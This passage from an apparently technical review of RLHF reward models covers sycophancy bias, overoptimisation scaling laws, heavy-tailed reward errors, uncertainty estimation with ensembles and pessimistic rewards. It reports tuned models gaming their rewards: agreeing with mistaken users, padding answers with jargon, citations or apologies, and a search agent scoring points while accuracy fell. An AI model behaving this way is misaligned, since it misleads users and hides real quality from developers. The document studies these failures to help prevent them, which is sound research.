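The same researchers checked how often reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. In their question-answering prompts, the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

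On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user had a higher average score than responses that corrected them. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user made a tentative suggestion. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so a developer who averaged over the whole set could miss the large minority where they did not. A few prompts have no factually correct answer, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

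To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, the researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one, which is good evidence for the direction of the effect. A PPO-trained version of the second model was also more sycophantic than the model it started from, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers compared two published models and did not train one against the reward models they had measured.

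Besides changing agreement, the two instructions may have made supportive answers warmer, more assertive or different in length. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone, so part of the measured gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. The best-of-N test reduces this concern somewhat, because the model wrote those answers without either instruction and the gap still predicted the direction.

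The theory assumes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. It also treats each prompt separately. A real language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit that training rewards on some prompts can spread to others where the gap is negative. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop the growth, but they have not tried it in training either.

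### When more training makes answers worse

The covariance formula holds for any property of an answer that has a bounded numerical value, including its true quality. Under weak pressure, average quality improves if better answers tend to get higher scores. Under strong pressure, only the highest-scoring answers matter. If the reward model has overrated those, quality falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

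Measuring overoptimisation takes many judgements of true quality, which would be expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model to stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and scored its outputs with the gold one.

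With both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, these curves fit the results:

best-of-N: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. (The paper calls them α and β, but that β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The gain in the best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning curve, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

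Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

At a given distance from the reference model, the gold score was the same whether or not training had used a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. The experiment also leaves out some of the errors that reach real users, because the gold model was itself a reward model. If it shared a bias with the smaller reward models, such as a preference for hedging, then amplifying that bias raised the gold score.

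Others have since found a similar rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted those results well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics reached its best score on a separate health benchmark, 31.2%, at around step 240. By step 600 its benchmark score was lower, while its training score had risen to 72%. On science questions, the fall was 22 percentage points.

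Two other recent cases show which traits grew. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy fell by 43 percentage points during training. Of 320 test questions, it got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average and filled up with citations and legal jargon. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent earned separate points for searching a lot, citing sources and following the format. Its reward held at about 0.50 while the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In both cases, a developer who watched only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of overoptimisation to a reward model that had learned to favour an odder trait, giving high scores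 to answers that contained apologies.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality can never exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2qM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and q is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others. The best training can do is to pick the best of the relevant ones, and the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve grows only like √(2 log n). Going from a thousand relevant answers to a million raises that maximum by only about 50%.

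To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew very nearly in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The tests used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not use human raters or train a language model.

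The rule implies that a developer should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going much further risks overoptimisation. The rule does not give a target KL divergence, because nobody knows q for a real dataset.

### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

Random noise in the scores does not explain why quality falls. Suppose that the score is true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that selecting for high scores then improves quality by a fixed fraction of the improvement in the score:

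variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality and the reward model's errors have equal variance, half of the apparent improvement is real. Quality grows more slowly than the score, but it can fall only if the errors are related to quality or take extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study extreme errors in reward models. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero. Very large errors are then rare, but still common enough that the KL penalty doesn't stop training from favoring outputs that have them.

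Suppose a tuned model behaves like the reference model except that, one time in 1,000, it gives an answer that scores 1,000. This adds about 1 to its average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model is roughly 0.001 × log(0.001/q), where q is the chance that the reference model gives such an answer. If the reference model's scores have a heavy tail, so that the chance of a score above x falls like 1/x³, then q is one in a billion and the divergence is only 0.014. If the chance falls like e^(−x), q is so small that the divergence is about 0.99.

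With a heavy tail, even rarer and more extreme answers would bring the same reward at a lower KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence goes to zero. The tuned model then barely differs from the reference model, so its answers are on average no better. The exponential formula cannot be used here because Z is infinite for every β.

The outlook is much better if errors have light tails and are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if quality also has no upper limit, lowering β can make the ideal tuned model's average quality arbitrarily high. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. It certainly fails for many of the biases researchers have measured, since a reward model that gives extra points for agreeing with a mistake makes its largest errors on bad answers.

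The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores and found none worth exploiting, since giving the best of them 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13. This is reassuring about those two reward models, but they are several years old, and other reward signals could have heavy tails. Capping the reward would remove the problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with another measure of distance, the Rényi divergence, and proves that this keeps the reward bounded for a broad class of tails.

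### Why low test error is not enough

A reward model can score existing answers accurately and still be badly wrong about the ones that training makes common. In the earlier example, suppose the agreeing answers that scored 5 deserved 0 and every other score was right. These overrated answers are 0.5% of what the reference model writes. The reward model's average error is 0.025, and only about 1% of randomly chosen pairs contain an overrated answer, so the reward model would look excellent on almost any test. Yet with β = 0.5, the tuned model gives an overrated answer 96% of the time.

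*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the tuned model it produces, rather than by its prediction error on the reference model's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes retraining the reward model periodically as the tuned model changes, giving more weight to comparisons of answers that the current model is likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chat.

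*R-Align* (2026) reports on two reward models that had similar scores on three standard benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one tuned model kept improving on outside tests. The other collapsed on general questions, science, code and instruction following.

### Benchmark accuracy and the results of training

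Even if a reward model perfectly ranked the answers that the language model is likely to write, that would not guarantee good results within a fixed training budget. Substituting the score itself for g in the covariance formula shows that, under weak pressure, the average score rises by the variance of the scores divided by β. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the likely answers, training has only a weak signal to learn from, even if the better answers always score slightly higher.

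*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for step-by-step training. As the reward variance falls, the time needed to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. This holds for improvements in true quality as well as in the score.

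In their main experiment, the researchers treated a strong open reward model's scores as the truth. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against these true scores, against five imperfect reward models, and against a compressed version of the true scores, which ranked all answers correctly but scored them close together. They first put all the scores on a common scale. The language model improved much more slowly with the compressed version than with reward models that correctly ranked only about 60% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one imperfect reward model worked better than the true scores. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

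After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy on the language model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the negative correlation is partly due to including the compressed version, so they do not show that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy on other models' answers was a poor guide. The reward model that had never trained on the language model's own answers was the most accurate of the five on other models' answers (76%) and the least accurate on the language model's own (59%). Razin and colleagues found that training with such reward models works poorly and tends to cause overoptimisation.

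The best reward model can differ from one language model to the next because reward variance depends on which answers the language model is likely to give. Razin and colleagues proved this and confirmed it with four public reward models and several language models from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score also had the highest variance. Training against it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but not the largest gain in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

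Best-of-N is an exception because it depends only on which answer scores highest, so flat scores do no harm and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found the same difference between the two uses. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. A reward model's score on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with how well its chosen answers did.

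Results were different when they trained a language model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The benchmark roughly identified the weakest ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results if they had started from the same model as the language model and their training prompts came from the same source. Performance dropped sharply if either differed, and some of the highest-scoring reward models were among those that failed to help.

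Other comparisons show that benchmarks do not reliably predict the results of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after training. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers trained one language model against each of 17 reward models. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while scores on a new benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. This suggests that a benchmark can be useful if it tests what the developer wants from the tuned model.

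Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters under the same training recipe. RewardBench scores tracked the reward models' quality overall, but a higher score did not always lead to a better language model after fine-tuning. How easily training could exploit a particular reward model mattered more. The language model raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained against the smallest reward model, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest.

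Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the recipe used to make the leaderboard's top reward model and apply it to the language model they plan to train, rather than download that reward model.

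## Estimating the reward model's uncertainty and carrying it through to the tuned model

The forecasts so far have used one reward model's scores. A developer can estimate how uncertain those scores are by training several reward models or by using a method that takes less compute. The developer can then work out how much the tuned model's behaviour depends on which equally good reward model is used.

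### Limited data, divided raters and shared errors

Suppose ten reward models predict how often raters will choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it. In one case, all ten predict 50%. In another, five predict 90% and five predict 10%. The average is 50% both times, but only in the second case would more comparisons help, because the existing data are not enough to determine what raters prefer. In the first case, all the models predict that raters are divided, and more comparisons would only confirm it.

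*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, gives the standard way to separate the two. Let Y be 1 if a rater chooses the agreeing answer and 0 otherwise, and let p be a model's predicted probability of that choice. Then

variance of Y = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p)

The first term comes from limited data (epistemic uncertainty) and the second from disagreement among raters (aleatoric uncertainty). When all ten models predict 50%, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. When five predict 90% and five predict 10%, the first is 0.16 and the second is 0.09. The total is 0.25 in both cases.

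Reward uncertainty here refers to the first term. The Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for the second by treating each rater's choice as a weighted coin flip. Raters can therefore disagree even when reward uncertainty is low.

Ambiguity in people's preferences is easy to confuse with the reward model's own uncertainty. Some methods treat a small gap between two answers' scores as a sign of uncertainty, but a small gap may just mean that raters are evenly divided. Others give each answer's score its own random noise, which pulls the predicted preferences towards 50%. That noise represents variation in people's judgements, so collecting more data would not remove it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) models the two separately within one reward model, using random features of each answer for the ambiguity in people's preferences and random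 weights in the final layer for the model's own uncertainty.

Neither term includes an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal such an error. They show that adding any pattern of error to the true quality of the answers and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. The scores and the disagreement between models would therefore be the same whether answers that agree with the user really are better or every reward model overrates them. A developer needs outside evidence, such as a check of the facts, to tell which is the case.

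### Training the same reward model several times

The most direct way to estimate reward uncertainty is to train an ensemble and see how much its members differ. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same 50,000 or so comparisons with the same settings. The models then scored answers from RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. For each pair of answers, the researchers calculated the variance across the ten models, first of the preferred answer's score and then of the difference between the two answers' scores. These are the medians:

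| Type of prompt | Variance of the preferred answer's score | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points on a 20-point scale, and much of it arises because some reward models score every answer higher than others do. These offsets don't affect the ideal tuned model, because adding the same number to every answer's score multiplies both the weights and Z by the same factor. Subtracting one answer's score from another's, using the same reward model, removes the offsets. On reasoning prompts, the standard deviation of this difference was only about 0.1, compared with about 2.1 for the score itself, so a developer who reported the spread of raw scores would make the uncertainty look about 20 times as large as it is.

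Medians also don't show how large the disagreement was in the worst cases. On hard chat prompts, the average variance of the difference was 0.80, more than three times the median, so a minority of pairs accounted for much of the disagreement.

Ensembles can avoid most of the offset problem with a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* calls this a crucial step that researchers often overlook.

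The ten reward models were only partly independent. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one reward model on top of Gemma 2B, then froze the language model and trained ten reward heads on it, so the heads could differ only in how they weighted the same features. Heads that share features can easily share a mistake. The very small disagreement among them on reasoning prompts is therefore closer to a lower limit on the uncertainty than to an estimate of it.

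Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained Google's T5 language model five times with different random seeds. They fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size (3 billion parameters), average accuracy was 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

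When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, for both tasks and every model size. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models agreed much more often than chance. Some of the disagreements were presumably near-ties, but not all, because reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen answers significantly lower than the model that had chosen them did. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave those answers higher scores than models from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some errors from pretraining.

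Eisenstein and colleagues also repeatedly sampled answers from the model being tuned during reinforcement learning and had pairs of reward models rank them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and the two reward models came from different pretraining runs. An ensemble's spread on the reference model's answers is therefore likely to understate its disagreement on the answers that training will produce. T5 is a small, old model, but reward models of any size have the same underlying problem, because the comparisons provide little information about answers unlike those the raters saw.

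Few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times. They can get some of the same variety more cheaply by building the reward models on different families of language models, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whose biases can persist after reward training on 100,000 or more comparisons. This measures more than chance variation in training because it includes the effect of the starting model, but the starting model is also the developer's choice.

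Variance estimates are also less reliable with fewer members. If the scores follow a bell curve, the variance estimated from m members has a relative error of about √(2/(m − 1)), which is 100% with three members, 71% with five and 32% with twenty. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, a method that relied on variances estimated from three members did worse than one that ignored uncertainty, but five members were enough to make the method worthwhile.

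### Cheaper estimates from a single reward model

An ensemble of large reward models takes a lot of compute to train and run. One alternative is to estimate the uncertainty in the last layer of a single reward model. This layer, the reward head, multiplies the activation vector h by a list of weights w. Training normally finds one best w, but a Bayesian last layer uses the Laplace approximation to estimate a bell curve of plausible weights around it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds this to an already trained reward model. The approximation covers only the head, which has about 512 parameters, and the language model underneath stays frozen.

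For two answers whose activation vectors differ by d, the standard deviation of the score gap is

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

The matrix H records how the answers in the training comparisons differed. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tested, H is the sum of ddᵀ over all the training comparisons, plus a constant λ on the diagonal that represents the prior.

Suppose a reward model has only two numbers in h, λ = 1, and the training data contain 99 comparisons in which the answers differed by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. For a new pair that differs by 1 in only the first number, the standard deviation of the gap is 1/√100, or 0.1. For a new pair that differs by 1 in only the second number, it is 1, because raters never compared answers that differed in that number.

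The calculation does not account for flaws in h. If the language model represents expertise and jargon in the same way, the calculated uncertainty can be small for a jargon-filled answer even though the reward model has never learned to distinguish expertise from jargon.

Interval methods instead estimate the range in which an answer's true rating would fall. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating instead of one score. For the 90% quantile, for example, training penalizes predictions that are too low nine times as heavily as predictions that are too high by the same amount. The median serves as the score, and the distance between outer quantiles gives a first measure of uncertainty.

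The researchers then correct these ranges on held-out answers with known ratings, a technique called conformal prediction. The predicted quantiles divide the scale into small intervals. For each held-out answer, the researchers start with the narrowest block and join neighbouring intervals to it until it contains the true rating, then count the intervals joined. With 99 held-out answers, they use the 90th smallest count for every new answer, which gives a range that contains the true rating at least 90% of the time.

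That guarantee holds without any assumption about the shape of the errors, but it requires new answers to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that nothing about their order or origin sets them apart. Reinforcement learning breaks this condition because it is meant to change the answers the model writes. The 90% coverage is also an average over all answers, so it could be 95% on ordinary answers and far lower on the unusual ones that training favours. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for individual answers, but it requires unlimited held-out data and quantile predictions that become exact.

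The width of such a range also reflects both limited data and disagreement among raters. If people rate an answer very differently, its range stays wide however much data the developer collects. Each range covers one answer, so it doesn't directly give the uncertainty of the reward gap between two answers.

### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ* tested four methods: an ensemble of small reward heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble whose members each have their own LoRA weights throughout the language model, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout. Dropout scores the same answer several times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and uses the spread of the scores as the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* did not test quantile or conformal methods. The researchers trained the reward models on three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested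 them on RewardBench.

Their ranking score counted how often a method was confident and right, and subtracted a penalty for being confident and wrong. A method counted as confident if its ranges for the two answers did not overlap. This test is demanding because the gap between two scores can be well established even when each score is uncertain.

The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better on one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian last layer and the ensemble of heads both rely on frozen features, and they did much better starting from a Skywork reward model already trained on about 26 million comparisons than from an ordinary Qwen 3 language model. Starting from an ordinary language model, LoRA ensembles and dropout did better because they could change the features. Most earlier work started from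 ordinary language models, so the researchers think the same methods could have given better results in that work.

Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. All four methods were similarly calibrated. The predicted preference probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, and the limits of the ranges by less than 0.01.

These results are useful for choosing a method, but we can learn little from them about reinforcement learning, which the researchers deliberately left out. A method that is well calibrated on RewardBench may be badly calibrated on the answers that a tuned model writes. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this may be because the reward models in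 that study's ensemble all started from the same pretrained model.

### From uncertain scores to uncertain behaviour

Users are affected by the tuned model's behaviour, so the developer needs to translate uncertainty about scores into uncertainty about behaviour. The exponential formula makes this possible without any reinforcement learning:

1. Sample many answers from the reference model for each prompt, and mark which ones have the trait.
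2. Score every answer with every member of the ensemble.
3. For one member, give each answer the weight w = exp(r/β), and calculate the trait's share for each prompt as the total weight of the answers with the trait divided by the total weight of all the answers.
4. Average that share over the prompts, then repeat for the other members and report the lowest, middle and highest results.

The order of the last step matters because the members' scores may differ widely on single prompts in ways that cancel out over a few hundred of them. If one member rewards agreement on every prompt, that difference won't cancel, and it is the kind the developer is looking for. The members' scores must also be on the same scale, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. Offsets need no correction, since they cancel within each prompt.

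Suppose 30% of the reference model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and an ensemble puts the reward gap for agreement at 0.2 ± 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each member gives all agreeing answers one score and all correcting answers another. The formula then multiplies the odds of agreement, 30 to 70, by exp(gap/β). With five members whose gaps range from −0.3 to 0.7, the tuned model's rate of agreement would be:

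| KL weight | Gap −0.3 | Gap 0 | Gap 0.2 | Gap 0.4 | Gap 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 30% | 34% | 39% | 46% |
| β = 1/3 | 15% | 30% | 44% | 59% | 78% |
| β = 0.1 | 2% | 30% | 76% | 96% | 99.8% |

With β = 1, the middle estimate is 34% and the range is 24% to 46%. With β = 1/3, the middle estimate is 44% and the range is 15% to 78%. The ensemble is equally uncertain about the scores in both cases, but the stronger pressure at lower β magnifies the effect of that uncertainty. By β = 0.1, the range covers almost everything from 0% to 100%. The direction of the change doesn't depend on β here, so training more gently would reduce the effect of a mistake but wouldn't help a developer tell whether the gap is positive or negative.

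A developer who has settled on one reward model knows its gap exactly, and its forecast is a single number. The range of forecasts measures how far the comparisons determine the tuned model's behaviour. If the range runs from 15% to 78%, the rate of sycophancy that users encounter will depend largely on a random seed.

Averaging the members' weights and calculating one share saves a step but gives a biased estimate. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) explains that the exponential function curves upwards, so the average of exp(r/β) is higher than exp(r/β) at the average score. Averaging the weights therefore gives uncertain answers a bonus. In the example, if all five members score correcting answers at 0, averaging the weights at β = 1/3 predicts 56% agreement, while the average of the five separate forecasts is 45%.

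Actual training runs show the same growth in risk. Banerjee and colleagues built a second ensemble, with 20 heads on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and used PPO to train a separate tuned model against each head. They kept the PPO random seed fixed so that differences between the tuned models would come from the reward. They repeated this for several target distances from the reference model. To judge the results, they used another reward model, trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth.

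| Limit on KL divergence | Pythia 1.4B no better than its reference model | Qwen2.5 7B no better than its reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 47.2% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 64.3% |

So a developer who picked one of these reward models at random and trained hard against it would have had a substantial chance of making the language model worse. That chance should be lower with better reward models, since these predicted held-out preferences correctly only 58.6% of the time on average. The Qwen results are less certain than the Pythia ones because the paper gives conflicting counts of the runs behind them, but the upward trend appears in both models.

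### Where the estimate breaks down

Reweighting works only if the sample contains enough of the answers that training will favour. The usual check is the effective sample size, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses for a related problem in reinforcement learning:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The effective sample size equals the number of answers if all the weights are the same, and it falls towards 1 if a single answer has nearly all the weight. When the reference model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the effective sample size is roughly the number of answers times exp(−s²/β²). With s = 1, a sample of 8,000 answers per prompt has an effective size of about 3,000 at β = 1, about 150 at β = 1/2, and about one at β = 1/3.

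The worked example avoids this problem only because all agreeing answers in it have the same score. With real scores and strong pressure, the estimate for each prompt would depend on whether the one top-scoring answer agreed with the user. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, but the sample would still lack the rare, very high-scoring answers that reinforcement learning can find. For the same bell curve, the effective share of the sample is exp(−2 × KL), so at a KL divergence of 5 it takes about 22,000 answers to get an effective sample of one.

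Best-of-N has the same difficulty. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reweights stored answers to grade-school maths problems to predict how best-of-N would perform. The effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256 and 10 at N = 512. A developer can, though, run best-of-N itself with each member of the ensemble, which requires more sampling but no training.

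Another weakness is that training may not reach the ideal solution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls the exponential formula a simplifying assumption about what training produces. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a model partway through training can have a lower reward than another model at the same KL divergence from the reference model, so this divergence doesn't show how well training has optimised the reward. They therefore trained a separate model roughly to convergence for each weight on the KL penalty.

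A developer can check for this after the first training run. The weights used to predict the trait's share also give predictions for the average score (the weighted average of r) and the KL divergence, which is that average divided by β, minus log Z. If the tuned model falls well short of both predictions, training has moved it less than the formula assumed, and the forecast range for the trait is probably too wide. If the model has reached the predicted divergence but not the predicted score, it has moved in a different direction, and the forecast may be wrong in ways the range doesn't cover.

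Training runs also differ when the reward stays the same. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. They repeated the training for one reward objective with three random seeds, and the results varied more between seeds than between that objective and a different one. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports something similar for maths problems. Its best combination of rewards beat the runner-up by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the winner's score ranged from 0.771 to 0.795 when retrained with other seeds. Larger differences, such as the gap to a model trained on basic rewards alone (0.609), were well outside that range.

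The reweighted range leaves out variation from the tuning seed, so the spread between real tuned models could be wider. Tuning one model per reward model, each with its own seed, would mix the effects of the reward model and the seed. Tuning several models against a single reward model, each with a different seed, measures the effect of the seed alone. If the two effects are independent, their variances add, so the developer can subtract the seed variance from the total to get the variance due to the reward model. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, for the same reason that three reward models do.

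Shared error is the most serious gap, because it can make the range narrow even when the rewards are wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against their most varied ensembles, whose members came from different pretraining runs, and found that the tuned models picked up habits that all or most of the members rewarded. In the helpful-dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data had a certain list format. After training, about half of the tuned model's answers had it, both when the model was trained against the ensemble and when it was trained against any one of three of the five members. Summaries became twice as long when the reward was for quality, but when it was for factual accuracy they became shorter and dropped numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

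Reward model ensembles probably disagree about borderline cases but often extrapolate in the same way far from the training data. Dropout and other methods that ignore how far an answer is from the data are likely to have the same weakness.

Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how much an ensemble misses. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The spread that the developer sees is then about σ × √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, it is only half the size of a typical member's error. Adding members doesn't help much either. Averaging J members reduces the error variance only as much as

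J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members would. For ten members with ρ = 0.75, that is about 1.3, and no number of members can raise it above 1/ρ, which is also about 1.3.

In the worked example, a spread of ±0.5 could then mean actual errors of about ±1. At β = 1/3, a gap of 0.2 ± 1 corresponds to a rate of agreement from 4% to 94%, compared with 15% to 78% using the ensemble's spread. The developer can't calculate ρ from the scores, because that would require separating the models' shared error from real quality.

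Estimating the error that reward models share takes an outside measure of quality. If a stronger judge's scores are treated as the truth, any noise in them looks exactly like an error shared by all the reward models. Afrin and Shihab therefore use two outside measures with unrelated errors. The developer subtracts each measure from the reward models' scores and calculates the covariance between the two sets of differences. The measures' own errors drop out, leaving the reward models' errors. This works best when the two measures are very different, such as an exact fact-check and a judge from an unrelated model family. Both are easy to find for a question about the capital of Australia. For advice on a quarrel or a short story, there is no exact check, and two human or AI judges may well share the reward models' biases.

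## Training when the reward is uncertain

A developer who has trained several equally good reward models still has to give the language model one score for each answer. Averaging the scores hides whether the reward models agreed. A pessimistic reward is lower where they disagree, so training is less likely to favour answers whose high scores may be mistakes. A pessimistic reward does not correct an error that all the reward models share. If the developer already knows of such an error, a penalty on the wrongly rewarded trait may work better.

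### The pessimistic reward

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives a general formula:

pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the reward models' scores for one answer, and β is the weight on the KL penalty. The formula comes from imagining an opponent who wants the answer to score badly. The opponent can shift weight from reward models that gave high scores to ones that gave low scores, but doing so adds a penalty of β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The pessimistic reward is the lowest sum of the weighted average score and this penalty that the opponent can reach.

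Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4. At β = 1, the opponent's best move raises the combined weight on the two low scores from 20% to 83%, which lowers the reward to 0.43.

Three simpler rules are special cases. When β is very large, the opponent can't afford to move any weight and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, moving weight costs almost nothing and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, it gives exactly mean − variance/(2β). The ten scores in the example have a variance of 1.6 but look nothing like a bell curve, so the variance formula is only an approximation:

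| KL weight | Mean | Exact formula | Variance formula | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.6 | −1 |
| β = 0.25 | 1.4 | −0.60 | −1.8 | −1 |

At β = 0.25 the variance formula gives a score below that of every reward model, which no weighting of their scores could justify.

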